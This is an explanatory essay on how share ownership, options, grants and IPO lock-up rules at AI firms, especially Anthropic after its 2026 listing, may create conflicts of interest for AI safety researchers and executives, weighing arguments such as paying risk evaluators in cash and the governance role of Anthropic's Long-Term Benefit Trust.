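# Financial stakes in AI firms and the independence of AI safety research

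## What counts as a financial stake, and what independence means

AI safety research is the study of whether AI systems can cause serious harm and how to prevent it. Much of it is done at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other companies that train the most capable systems, which pay many of their staff partly in shares. Other safety researchers live on grants, some from donors whose wealth comes from the same companies. People in the field disagree about how far to trust research done under these conditions.

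The clearest case is a researcher who owns shares in an AI company and decides whether its new model (the trained program behind a product such as a chatbot) is safe to release. If she says no, the company can't sell the model until it fixes the problem, and her shares may lose value. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is in a similar position. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risk, he and an official called the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is good enough and on any release that depends on it. Amodei held about 240 million shares ahead of the company's stock-market listing, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*.

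*Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported on 30 November 2026 that Amodei had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. He has a conflict of interest by definition, whether one takes the pause as evidence that the shares do not sway him or, more cynically, as good publicity.

### What safety researchers do

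Evaluations test things like whether a model could help someone attack a computer network or make a biological weapon. Large sums depend on the results. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which drew on more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, notes that risk assessments decide whether systems costing billions of dollars can be used. Alignment research tries to make models behave as their makers intend.

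Companies also write risk reports, which combine test results into an overall verdict. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes numbered claims, including that the expected harm from known misalignment (a model acting on aims its makers did not intend) is low. Anthropic's own experts draft these reports every three to six months, and the company publishes them with some passages blacked out. The Singapore document leaves out policy research, which asks what rules governments and companies should adopt. But a new rule can cost a company as much as a failed test, so money matters there too.

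Financial stakes are more likely to bias some of these kinds of work than others. Tests and risk reports end in a safety finding, a conclusion about whether a model or practice is acceptably safe, and an unfavorable one can delay a release. A better alignment method usually also improves the product, so a shareholder who works on alignment has less reason to hide her results, though she may have some reason to oversell them.

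### Conflict of interest, bias and dishonesty

*Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (Bosten and Kleinberg, 2025), a study of papers on language technology, takes its definition of a conflict of interest from a 2001 book by Michael Davis and Andrew Stark. Under this definition, a person has a conflict of interest when a relationship requires her to exercise judgment on someone else's behalf and she has an interest that tends to make that judgment less reliable than it would normally be. An interest can be any influence, loyalty, concern or emotion that tends to have this effect.

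Whether a safety tester's shares in her employer create a conflict of interest depends on whom she is judging for. If she judges only on behalf of her employer, owning shares arguably helps, since it makes her want what the employer wants. The conflict arises because people outside the company also rely on her judgment. Bero and Grundy (2016), in *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest*, say that researchers owe their judgment to other scientists and to the public, who make decisions based on the results. Anthropic accepts something similar in its scaling policy, where it says it aims to make the benefits of its models exceed their costs for the world at large.

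Under this definition, a person can have a conflict of interest without doing anything wrong, or doing anything at all. The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, written for American medicine, describes a conflict as a set of circumstances that creates a risk. Finding a conflict is "a judgment about the situation and not about the professional."

A conflict of interest may bias a person's judgment, so that mistakes fall more often on one side than the other, and the person may well not notice. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of Interest and the Intrusion of Bias*, give the example of a lawyer who talks up the chances of winning while negotiating with the other side, then must give the client a sober estimate of the same chances. The lawyer can get that estimate wrong without lying. Dishonesty is different, because it means stating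 what one knows to be false or concealing what one knows matters.

A tester with a financial stake in the firm is biased if she reads an ambiguous result as harmless because, without quite realising it, she hopes it is. She is dishonest if she sees a clear failure and leaves it out of the report. If she reports everything accurately and recommends delay, she is neither, but she still has a conflict of interest. Davis draws a similar line for bribes, in a passage quoted in the review essay *Conflicts of Interest and Self-Dealing in the Professions* (2004). He says the offer of a bribe can create a conflict of interest, but a bribe itself generally creates something worse, disloyalty at least and sometimes a crime.

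The review essay defends a rival to Davis's definition, under which a person has a conflict only if the clash of interests makes it *difficult* for her to do her duty. Someone who doesn't care about her cousin has only an apparent conflict when her duties go against the cousin's interests. By the same reasoning, a safety researcher who did not care about money could hold a fortune in shares without having a conflict.

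That may be the better account of her thinking, but it is hard for outsiders to use. The National Academies committee points out that other people usually cannot establish a professional's motives reliably, and that a serious attempt would be intrusive and slow. The definition that looks only at the situation seems more workable for judging research that strangers have to rely on.

People also disagree about whether money deserves special attention. Bero and Grundy recount a 2005 Scottish tobacco case in which the judge thought the cigarette company's well-paid experts less biased than the other side's unpaid experts, who had given their careers to the subject. Bero and Grundy think this confuses interests in general with conflicts of interest, and they offer some rules of thumb for telling the two apart. A person can in principle get rid of a conflict, for example by selling shares, but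 not of their training or past. A conflict also pushes in a consistent direction, and its effects can spread well beyond one person, as when a sponsor shapes a whole literature.

On this account, a researcher's shares in an AI company are a conflict, but her long-held belief that AI is dangerous is only an interest. *Understanding "interests"* (2025), a historical study, argues by contrast that definitions should also cover non-financial interests. Jeremy Bentham, for example, counted power and curiosity among the interests that drive people. Bero and Grundy's rule about direction also fits AI less well than drug trials, because people disagree about which way shares in an AI company would bias research.

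### The kinds of stake

A financial stake is anything that makes a person or group richer or poorer when a firm's value changes. The obvious kind is equity, which means shares of ownership in a company. Staff often hold equity as options, which are rights to buy shares at a price fixed in advance. Options magnify changes in value. An option to buy at $10 is worth $20 when the share price is $30, but if the share price falls by a third, to $20, the option loses half its value. Financial Express lists roughly 9.5 million Anthropic shares for the company's finance chief, Krishna Rao, but he holds only 153,960 of them outright, and the rest are options.

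Vesting is the schedule on which employees come to own the equity their employer promised them, and those who leave early give up whatever has not yet vested. While a company is private, its staff cannot simply sell their shares on an exchange. They may be able to sell some in a tender offer, a sale the company helps organise, so the company may also have a say in who takes part. An initial public offering, or IPO, is the first sale of a company's shares on a stock exchange, after which anyone can buy them. People familiar with Anthropic's IPO expected it to value the company at $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*.

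Salary and career are also a stake, though a looser one than shares. A tester paid only in cash does not lose money when the share price dips, but she may lose her job if the company shrinks, or miss a promotion if her managers come to see her as an obstacle. Replacing shares with cash therefore removes one conflict of interest but leaves a smaller one. The ethicist Michael Bayles, quoted in the 2004 review essay, thought that every method of paying professionals creates some conflict of interest. Professionals paid per service have a reason to provide too many services, and those on a salary have a reason to do too little.

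Grants from donors who hold shares in AI firms can also give researchers an indirect stake. A researcher at a charity may own no shares and still depend on a firm's value, because her funder will have more to give if the firm does well. She may rarely think about this link, but it can affect a whole field if a few such donors pay for much of the work.

The last kind, shares already promised to charity, is the hardest to classify. Amodei has the right to vote about 4.6 million Anthropic shares that belong to donor-advised funds, which are charitable accounts whose donors recommend where the money goes. Shares in such a fund cannot make the donor richer, but they can bring more money to causes the donor cares about. The Davis and Stark definition counts both "loyalty" and "concern" as interests, so some conflict remains after the gift. It would end or nearly end if the fund sold the shares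 and held something else.

### Three questions about independence

Independence is the freedom to choose questions, reach findings and publish them without losing pay, wealth, funding or access. In practice it depends on who pays the researcher, who grants access to the models, and who can stop publication. Payment matters partly because findings in medical, tobacco and nutrition research have tended to favour whoever paid for them. Access matters because nobody can test an unreleased model unless the company lets them. Control over publication matters because a sponsor who has it can withhold a study's findings, even if the study was well funded and had full access.

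Anthropic's rules for the outside experts who review its risk reports cover all three. The reviewing organisation, the people doing the review and their superiors must have no financial interest in Anthropic. Reviewers also should not be teams that depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies continuing to work with them. They see a version of the report with almost nothing redacted, and they may publish anything except confidential information, including criticism of how the company handled the review. Anthropic picks the reviewers, but it needs the approval of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that can appoint most of the company's board.

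Three invented researchers show how the questions come apart.

Ana tests models at a frontier AI firm, which pays her a salary and shares. She can examine models months before the public hears of them, and no outsider knows them as well. The firm also controls her access and decides which of her results are published. She is not independent in any of these respects, but she could still be scrupulous and right.

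Ben works for a non-profit that tests the same firm's models. He owns no shares. Most of the non-profit's money comes from a donor who was an early investor in the firm. The firm lends Ben a model for three weeks under an agreement that lets it remove trade secrets from his report but not change his conclusions. He can publish more freely than Ana. But the firm doesn't have to invite him back, and his funder gains or loses money as the firm's value changes. His independence depends a good deal on whether the non-profit could survive losing either the donor's money or access to the firm's models.

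Chloe is a professor. Her university pays her salary and cannot block her papers, and she studies models that anyone can download, so she needs nobody's permission. She also advises the firm two days a month for a fee, under a contract that forbids her to disclose what she learns there. For most of her work, she is the most independent of the three. But if she writes about that firm, she has a conflict of interest and the contract limits what she can say.

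Chloe's conflict would also be easy to miss. Bosten and Kleinberg found that 27.65% of 58,687 papers in their field had at least one author with a company affiliation, but they relied on the affiliations printed on the papers. A professor who listed only her university would count as purely academic, however much she earned from consulting.

### Where people disagree

Some people think financial stakes bias safety research toward reassurance. *Pay Risk Evaluators in Cash, Not Equity* (Scholl, 2024) argues that the people who should sound the alarm stand to lose huge sums if they do. Others think shareholders can still do honest work, and that a warning carries more weight when the person giving it stands to lose money. A third view is that stakes encourage alarm, because talk of danger advertises how powerful the product is and may lead to rules that burden smaller rivals more. Mint reported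 that Anthropic told investors in its own share prospectus that AI might evolve beyond human control. A fourth view is that readers should judge an argument by its content and ignore who gains from it.

People who fear false reassurance and people who fear false alarm agree that money influences findings. They disagree about the direction, which depends largely on whether bad safety news lowers or raises a company's value. Defenders of researchers who own shares dispute how much money affects people who take their work seriously. Those who would look only at the argument assume readers can check it, which is more true of some work than others. Anyone with the skill can repeat Chloe's experiments on a model she downloaded, but readers of a redacted risk report have to take part of it on trust.

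## How much money is tied to AI firms, and how staff turn shares into cash

How much a researcher with shares could lose by reporting a problem depends on how many she owns and what the firm is worth. Both have grown very fast at Anthropic. The company's stock-market listing in November 2026 required it to publish some of these figures.

### Anthropic's valuation, round by round

A private company's valuation comes from its latest sale of shares. The post-money valuation is the price investors paid per share multiplied by the total number of shares, including the new ones. In February 2026, Anthropic announced that it had raised $30 billion at a post-money valuation of $380 billion, so the new investors got about 8% of the company. The other $350 billion is the value of the existing shares at the price the new investors paid, though nobody had offered to buy them all for that amount.

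Anthropic was valued at $61.5 billion in March 2025, according to *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic* (Nolan, 2026). Its valuation reached $183 billion that September and about $350 billion in November, after Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion and Nvidia up to $10 billion, according to *Anthropic taps IPO lawyers as it races towards listing ahead of OpenAI* (Business Standard, 2025). Anthropic (2026) announced on 28 May that it had raised another $65 billion since its February round, at a valuation of $965 billion.

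The IPO came in November, at $83 a share. Mint put the resulting valuation at around $1.5 trillion "fully diluted", which counts options and other rights to shares as if their holders had already used them. That is about 24 times the valuation 20 months earlier.

An employee's shares did not rise 24-fold over the same period, because some of the increase is simply the cash that new investors put in. The price of one share is a better guide to staff wealth. Financial Express gives $17.66 for the end of 2025, and Free Press Journal's *Here's How Much Anthropic's Seven Co-Founders Could Each Be Worth* works out $58.90 for the round in May, after adjusting for a later ten-for-one share split. So the IPO price was 4.7 times the price less than eleven months before. (The investors in May bought preferred shares, which carry extra rights, so the May figure probably overstates what an ordinary share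 was worth then.)

Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion by the end of June 2026 and had $112.4 billion in cash, according to Mint. Its IPO then raised $81.3 billion, and a private sale of shares to other technology companies raised another $26 billion, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* The banks running the IPO also had an option to buy more shares, and finanzen.at's *Where Will Anthropic Stock Be in 5 Years?* (2026) gives a final IPO total of about $93.5 billion.

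Anthropic's share price has been public since 19 November, but it is not very stable. Only 6% of the company trades freely, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic falls up to 7% as insider selling fears grow*, so fairly small sales can move the price. In the first seven sessions it ranged from $73.85 to $115.10. On 4 December it closed at a record $126, and the German article *Anthropic Aktie auf Rekordhoch* (2026) put the company's market value at about $1.66 trillion. That figure leaves out options and other rights to shares, which the $1.5 trillion IPO valuation included. Counted the same way, the December value would be nearer $2.3 trillion.

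### OpenAI, SpaceX and Google

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, is still private. *OpenAI-Aktie* (Walter, 2026) gives its valuation as $157 billion in November 2024, $500 billion in October 2025 and $852 billion in March 2026, when it raised $122 billion. In August 2026 OpenAI bought back shares from staff at the same valuation, which Anthropic's had passed by then.

OpenAI filed confidentially for an IPO in June 2026, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September that it had delayed the listing, NPR reported. Some reports suggest it will list in 2027.

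SpaceX owns xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026). SpaceX listed in June 2026 and raised $75 billion, a total that later rose to $85.7 billion. It also launches rockets and sells satellite internet, so a safety problem with Grok would probably move its share price less than a similar problem with Claude would move Anthropic's. The same is true of Google, whose parent company, Alphabet, had a market value of $3.49 trillion in mid-November. A Google safety researcher with $1 million of Alphabet shares therefore stands to gain or lose much less from any one model than an Anthropic researcher with $1 million of Anthropic shares.

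### The large corporate shareholders

After the IPO, Amazon owns 14.7% of Anthropic and Google 13.7%, according to an amended filing reported in Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter*. At $83 a share, those stakes were worth roughly $159 billion and $149 billion. Neither company can vote its shares, and Amazon has no seat on Anthropic's board.

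Amazon's exposure to Anthropic is larger than 14.7% because it made much of its investment through convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares. If it converted all of them, it would own about 23.8% of the company. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who analyzed the prospectus (the document a company must publish before selling shares to the public), thinks readers should assume the notes have already been converted. Amazon has already recorded part of the gain in its accounts, including $16.8 billion before tax in the first quarter of 2026 alone, according to Nolan.

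Both companies also do a lot of business with Anthropic. Anthropic has committed to spend at least $110 billion on Amazon's cloud services through April 2036, whether or not it uses them, and 48% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to NDTV Profit. Google also competes with Anthropic through its own Gemini models.

These cross-holdings give people at other companies a small stake in Anthropic. Just before the IPO, Google's Anthropic shares were worth about 4% of Alphabet's market value, so a Google employee with $1 million of Alphabet shares indirectly held about $40,000 of Anthropic. That is unlikely to sway anyone, and a Google researcher who found a flaw in Claude might well help her employer by publishing it. Still, staff at rival firms are not quite disinterested judges of each other's models, since they may have financial reasons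 both to praise and to criticize them.

Stakes smaller than these two are less well documented, because the prospectus did not have to name holders with less than 5%. Asianet Newsable collected press reports that put the stake of the investment firm ICONIQ Capital at about $17 billion, Menlo Ventures at $14 billion and Spark Capital at $7 billion. It also named Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder and longtime funder of AI safety research, as an investor, but gave no figure for his stake. A public benefit subsidiary of Anthropic holds almost 847 million shares, a little under 5% of the company, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*.

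### From a grant to money in the bank

An employee's stake starts with a grant. Krishna Rao, Anthropic's finance chief, joined in 2024 and received 14 million options to buy shares at $1.30 each. A quarter of them vested after one year, and he would have lost them all if he had left before then. The remainder vests in equal monthly portions over the next three years.

Each of those options was worth $81.70 at the IPO, the $83 share price minus the $1.30 exercise price. About 292,000 of them vest every month, so staying another month was worth nearly $24 million to Rao. He doesn't do safety research, and few employees have grants near that size. But a tester with a thousandth of his options would still give up about $24,000, on top of her salary, for each month she left early.

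Anthropic also pays staff in restricted stock units (RSUs), promises to hand over shares once certain conditions are met. Unlike options, RSUs cost the employee nothing to turn into shares. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus* explains that most of these units require the employee to work for four years, with units vesting along the way, and the IPO paperwork to take effect. Until November 2026, even someone who had served the full time could not have sold these units, because they weren't shares yet.

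At the end of June, Anthropic still expected to record $23.7 billion in RSU costs over the following years, mostly as staff completed their remaining service. Companies normally value such awards at the share price on the day they grant them, so the units are probably worth a good deal more now.

Companies that want to keep their staff usually let them sell some vested shares before an IPO. In 2025 Anthropic offered to buy shares from current and former employees with at least two years' service, at the $61.5 billion valuation. The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month* reports that each could sell up to 20% of their shares, capped at $2 million. The cap only affected people with more than $10 million in shares.

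A much larger tender offer of about $6 billion followed in February 2026. By June, staff at OpenAI and Anthropic had cashed out a combined $14 billion, according to *AI liquidity* (Wilson, 2026).

OpenAI's share sales have let individuals cash out more. In October 2025, more than 600 current and former employees sold $6.6 billion of shares, and 75 of them sold the maximum of $30 million each, according to The Cryptonomist's *$6.6B OpenAI secondary share sale values the company at $852B* (2026). (The title is wrong about the valuation, which was $500 billion at the time.) Those 75 people received about a third of the money, and the others averaged around $8 million each.

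Outside investors such as Thrive Capital and SoftBank bought employees' shares in OpenAI's earlier offers. In August 2026 OpenAI itself bought about $7 billion of employees' shares, according to Mint's *OpenAI lets employees cash out $7 billion ahead of potential IPO*. Whoever pays, the company decides when a sale happens, who may take part and how much each person can sell. An employee who wants to sell her shares to avoid a conflict of interest therefore can't do so freely.

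### Anthropic's rules for selling after the IPO

An IPO normally comes with a lock-up, an agreement that stops insiders from selling their shares for a few months so that they don't flood the market. Anthropic's lock-up is looser than usual at first but stricter later. Employees other than the founders could sell 10% of their shares on the first day of trading and can sell another 35% after the company publishes its first quarterly results, early in 2027.

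After that, most of them will have to use a 10b5-1 plan, named after a rule of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American stock market regulator. The employee commits in writing to how many shares she will sell, at what price and on what date. Teresa Greenip, a financial adviser to Anthropic employees quoted in Mint, says staff can set up these plans only in a five-day window around each set of quarterly results. The SEC requires at least 30 days between making a plan and the first sale, and Anthropic is extending that to 60 for many employees. Most large technology companies require such plans only of senior managers, and other staff can usually sell whenever they like outside certain blackout periods.

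An employee with 100,000 vested shares on the day of the IPO could sell 10,000 that day, for about $970,000 before tax at the closing price of $97.17. After the first results, she can sell another 35,000 at the market price then. For the other 55,000, she has to wait for a plan. The market value of her 100,000 shares ranged from $7.4 million to $11.5 million in the first seven sessions and was $12.6 million on 4 December, but she could not have sold them all at those prices.

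Suppose she is a safety tester and finds in the summer of 2027 that an unreleased model can do something dangerous. Under the plans, she can't rush to sell before the news gets out. The rule exists largely to stop her from profiting from what she knows. But she also has to keep the shares while she writes her report. Even if she decided today to sell everything as soon as the rules allowed, she would probably still own some until the spring.

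Mint reports that employees may also be able to borrow against their shares to buy a house. A loan gives them cash without a sale, but it makes a conflict of interest worse, because they still lose money if the share price falls and they also owe the bank.

The founders have a longer lock-up of up to a year, although they may transfer up to 29% of their shares from around May 2027, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry*. Each of the seven sold 3,378,378 shares in the IPO, around 1.4% of their holding, for about $280 million. These sales add up to almost exactly the 23.65 million shares that existing holders sold in the IPO, so it seems no other insider took part.

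### What founders and staff hold

The table lists the main holdings right after the IPO. The values for the founders and the two companies are the number of shares multiplied by $83. At the 4 December price, they would be about 50% higher.

| Holder | Holding | Approximate value | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 14.7% | $159 billion | Amended filing, via Asianet Newsable |
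| Google | 13.7% | $149 billion | Amended filing, via Asianet Newsable |
| Each of the seven founders | 237 to 241 million shares | $20 billion | Prospectus, via Financial Express |
| About 5,300 employees together | Not published | $232 billion | Estimate, via NPR |

The figures for the founders' stakes are the most reliable, because companies must disclose how many shares their directors and top officers hold. One founder, Chris Olah, leads Anthropic's research on interpretability, a large part of AI safety research that tries to work out what happens inside a model. He kept 239.5 million shares after the IPO, worth $19.9 billion at $83 a share and about $30 billion on 4 December. No other safety researcher's stake is so well documented. All seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, but the pledges are not legally binding.

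The $232 billion for employees is an estimate, but a figure in the prospectus suggests it is about right. Up to 316 million shares belonging to staff, former staff, consultants and directors other than the founders could be sold on the first day. If that was 10% of their holdings, they held about 3.2 billion shares, worth $262 billion at $83 each. This is slightly more than the estimate, as expected, because it includes people who have left.

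The $232 billion averages about $44 million per employee, but it is unevenly distributed. Mint cites estimates from a marketplace for private shares that about 5,100 employees have more than $1 million in shares, 2,800 have more than $10 million and nearly 600 have more than $100 million. If these estimates are right, the median employee has a bit over $10 million. SpaceX has about four times as many employees, and its IPO in June reportedly made around 4,400 of them millionaires.

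How much an employee's stake is worth depends mostly on when they joined. The 940 people Anthropic employed at the end of 2024 stand to gain the most. An employee who got options on $1 million of stock in 2024 would on average have about $66 million once the options vest, according to a New York Times analysis of the prospectus reported by Weinberg in *Anthropic's IPO turns tech researchers into overnight millionaires*. Rao's grant implies nearly the same figure. At $1.30 a share, $1 million of stock was about 769,000 shares, which were worth $64 million at the IPO price.

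This calculation is for a typical grant, and it doesn't show how many people received one that size. It also assumes that they stay until the whole grant vests and sell nothing in the meantime. Someone who sold 20% of her shares in the 2025 buyback was paid a price based on a $61.5 billion valuation, and missed most of the rise in the value of those shares.

### Holdings that nobody has published

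Anthropic's final prospectus, dated 18 November 2026, is on EDGAR, the SEC's public database, according to Financer's *Anthropic IPO*. It is the best source on who owns the company, but it lists individual holdings only for people at the top. No public figure exists for the safety staff as a group, and the estimates for all employees don't divide them by team. Safety researchers may have more than the average employee, since Anthropic hired many people in its early years because they worried about AI. They may also have less, if the company offered bigger grants to engineers its rivals were trying to hire. Both guesses are reasonable, but they don't help much in judging a particular risk report.

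It is also unclear how much of their wealth staff still have at risk. The 316 million shares were the most that could be sold on the first day, and actual sales may have been lower. Employees also don't have to announce when they sell, donate or borrow against their shares. Two testers who joined on the same day with the same grant could now have very different stakes if one sold at every opportunity and the other never sold.

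Even less is public about OpenAI, which has not published a prospectus. The October 2025 share sale shows that at least 75 current or former employees had $30 million or more in shares, but it doesn't show what jobs they did or how many shares they kept.

Since the IPO, outside researchers can own Anthropic shares too. A professor who studies Claude can buy them through any broker and doesn't have to tell anyone unless her university or a journal asks. Many people will soon own some without choosing to, because the company is due to join the Nasdaq 100, a list of large companies that many investment funds copy, on 21 December. A large personal holding would be worth declaring, unlike a few dollars in a pension fund, but only the professor can report it.

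## The view that shares tilt safety work toward reassurance

In September 2024, Adam Scholl made this case in *Pay Risk Evaluators in Cash, Not Equity*, a short post on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk. He suspects that making advanced AI safe will be hard, but writes that even if it turns out to be easy, companies still have to get the basics right. He thinks the way they pay their safety staff is a basic failure.

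He says AI companies pay nearly all their staff substantially in equity, including the people who decide whether a new model is safe to build and release. That equity will probably lose value if a company stops building and releasing new models. So almost everyone whose job is to warn of danger "risks personally losing huge sums of money" by doing so.

The claim about pay is easy to check, since the companies' job listings offer equity. The claim about price is less certain, because delaying one model is a much smaller step than giving up on new models, and people disagree about whether bad safety news lowers a company's value at all. Scholl objects to the conflict of interest itself, which he calls extreme, and doesn't allege that anyone has suppressed a finding.

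### What a warning could cost

Suppose an evaluator has $10 million in Anthropic shares, roughly what the median employee holds according to the estimates Mint cited. If she finds a serious flaw in a new model, the company holds the model back, and the share price falls by 5%, she loses $500,000 by doing her job properly.

A 5% fall would be a large reaction to one finding, since on 4 December it would have cut Anthropic's market value by about $83 billion. The share price also moves that much for unrelated reasons, and it swung by far more in its first seven sessions, so she could hardly distinguish a $500,000 loss from ordinary price movements. She might still mind the loss more if she had caused it.

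She also loses the money only if her managers accept the finding and delay the model, and investors then hear about it and care. If the chance of all of this happening is one in five, her expected loss is $100,000, or 1% of her stake. The expected loss is smaller if a colleague would have found the same flaw a week later.

The share price might also take months to react to a delay, because outsiders may not know that an unreleased model is behind schedule. If she keeps quiet, the flaw may surface after release and hurt the price more than a delay would have. A shareholder who expects to hold for years therefore has a financial reason to speak up. That reason is weaker if she can sell before the trouble appears. It is also weak for harms that nobody would trace back to the model, and for a catastrophe so large that the share price would hardly matter.

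Losing her job is probably a bigger worry than a fall in the share price. Suppose she has another $5 million in unvested shares. If her managers push her out, she loses all of them, whatever investors think of the model. Even a 5% chance of this is an expected loss of $250,000, two and a half times her expected loss from the share price. A 5% fall in the price would also cost Anthropic's employees $11.6 billion in total, if the estimate of their holdings is right, and that could make her uncomfortable even if she isn't greedy.

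So the sums in Scholl's argument seem to matter less for one tester than they first appear to, and more for whoever makes the final decision. Amodei doesn't need a superior to accept a finding before it affects the company. A 5% fall from the 4 December price would cost him about $1.5 billion on paper. He paused new releases anyway, which is some evidence against the view, unless investors like the pause.

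### Paying evaluators in cash

Scholl proposes paying risk evaluators in cash. One commenter on his post wondered whether the companies had the money. Another estimated that mid-level engineers and researchers at large AI companies earn $800,000 to $900,000 a year, about two-thirds of it in equity, so replacing the equity of a thousand people would cost some $600 million a year. But evaluators are a small part of the staff. On the same figures, replacing the equity of fifty evaluators would cost about $30 million a year, which Anthropic could easily afford.

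Deciding who counts as an evaluator is harder. The discussion under the post mentions company leaders, safety staff and red-teamers, who attack a model to find its weaknesses. One participant would have liked all technical and policy staff to give up equity but thought it might cost too much. A narrow definition leaves out engineers who supply much of the evidence. It also makes moving between teams awkward, since a researcher who joined the evaluators would have to change how she is paid. And at Anthropic, paying only the testers in cash would not change the stakes of the executives who approve the risk assessment.

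Matching the value of the shares is harder still. Anthropic's 2024 option grants have gained so much that an evaluator who had taken their grant-date value in cash would now be far poorer than her colleagues, so ambitious researchers might well avoid the evaluation team. Since the IPO, she could also use the cash to buy Anthropic shares, so the remedy now needs a rule against buying them.

Other people in the discussion suggested "windfall equity" that pays out only if AI safely makes the world much better, or paying evaluators nothing until they turn out to be right, then giving them a huge prize. The first would require someone to judge when the world had improved enough, and the second would shut out anyone who needs a salary.

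The main objection in principle was that evaluators should own as many shares as everyone else, because a warning is more credible when it could cost the evaluator money, and because colleagues will treat them as part of the team. Another participant thought this was backwards, because a company should act on risk estimates by rules it set in advance, whatever an estimate cost the person who made it. The objector agreed but didn't expect companies to work that way, and still favored cash.

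### Thresholds, questions and people

Paying staff in cash instead of shares would not remove every pressure on a risk assessment. Holden Karnofsky led the rewriting of Anthropic's scaling policy in February 2026. The old version could have forced the company to pause, even if its competitors didn't, once a model crossed certain capability thresholds (levels of ability that call for stronger safeguards). In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) describes "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities". He attributes it to the damage a pause would have done to the company for little public benefit, and doesn't mention anyone's shares. He also doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls, though as an employee he isn't a neutral witness.

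Still, this is the kind of pressure that Scholl's view predicts, and owning shares would add to it, because damage to the company also hurts its shareholders. Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of GovAI, an AI policy research group, describe the same incentive. A company has a reason not to declare that a model has crossed a threshold if doing so triggers very costly measures.

One way out is to change the threshold. Anthropic's old policy had one for a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. If Anthropic reached it, it would have had to explain how it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. The February version replaced this with a single threshold that seems much higher, a model able to compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one. Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic also dropped its promise to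 provide the explanation and its commitment to pause.

A suspicious reader will think the company changed a limit because it was about to exceed it. Karnofsky answers that people can report risk more honestly when an unwelcome conclusion has no drastic automatic consequence. Williams and Freund disliked the changes at first but came to support them, partly for this reason. If they are right, the new policy reduces the pressure to reach reassuring conclusions, but it also lets the company release a model it considers risky. The documents are consistent with both readings, and neither reading shows whether shares played any part.

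It also matters which dangers a company looks for, since it is unlikely to report one it never studied. The February policy omitted cyber operations, which the old one had listed for active assessment, without explanation. Williams and Freund guess that the company thought cyber operations were unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Two months later Anthropic restricted access to its Claude Mythos model because of the model's hacking abilities, NPR reported. So the company did test for the danger and act on it, but leaving a subject out of the policy makes it easier to ignore next time.

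Evidence is often ambiguous, so bias can affect how people interpret it. In May 2025 Anthropic switched on stricter safeguards because it could no longer make a good enough case that a model posed a low risk of helping novices build chemical or biological weapons. More than nine months later, Karnofsky says, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high, despite a well-funded trial. Anthropic acted cautiously in this case, which counts against the idea that it always interprets ambiguous evidence as reassuring.

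If the most worried researchers leave a company and the others stay for their shares, its findings can also become more reassuring without anyone changing their mind. OpenAI lost several safety staff in 2024, including Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led a team working on the control of future AI systems. Leike said he worried that the company had moved away from a culture focused on safety.

Anthropic's leaders seem to see a similar risk in hiring. Fore (2026) reports in *Anthropic's potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* that the company asks candidates how they would feel if it gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and the stock fell to zero. One candidate admitted they would not be happy. The question is a good one, but it probably screens candidates less well than it appears to, since some reportedly spend more than $4,000 on interview coaching.

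### Staff and shareholders on the same side

Legal scholars worry more about what a rich workforce can do together. Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales coined the term "amoral drift" for the way market pressure erodes a company's social aims. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School first applied it to AI companies in 2023. He wrote that no corporate planner had found a watertight way to stop it, according to Board Agenda's *Avoiding AI catastrophe is beyond corporate governance* (2023).

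*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, describes how OpenAI and Anthropic designed their boards to resist outside shareholders but also gave large stakes to their employees and to technology companies that supply the two firms. It calls these groups "superstakeholders". An ordinary shareholder who dislikes a safety decision can sell their shares, but researchers whom the company can't replace can put pressure on it by threatening to leave.

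Something like this happened at OpenAI in November 2023, when its non-profit board fired Sam Altman. Employees were about to sell shares at a valuation of roughly $86 billion. Clark, Holmes and Victor spoke to three former employees for *OpenAI’s $86 Billion Share Sale in Jeopardy Following Altman Firing*, and all three expected the sale to collapse or go through at a lower price. Around 700 of the 770 staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, and within days the board took Altman back. The share sale closed in February 2024 at a valuation of $80 billion.

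The staff may have had other motives, such as loyalty to Altman or anger at a sudden decision, and the *Harvard Law Review* chapter admits that it can only speculate. But the money probably played some part.

At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust can appoint four of the seven directors. NPR reported that dissolving the trust takes the agreement of all seven founders and a majority of voting shareholders. Staff votes matter more because Amazon and Google can't vote their shares. Tallarita told NPR that in a fight over whether to hold a model back for more tests, founders and employees could "basically ally against the trustee and neutralize their control rights". Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, said the trust and the founders agreed on delaying Mythos, but at a time when they felt they were ahead of their rivals. Nobody has yet seen how the trust and the founders would resolve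 a disagreement.

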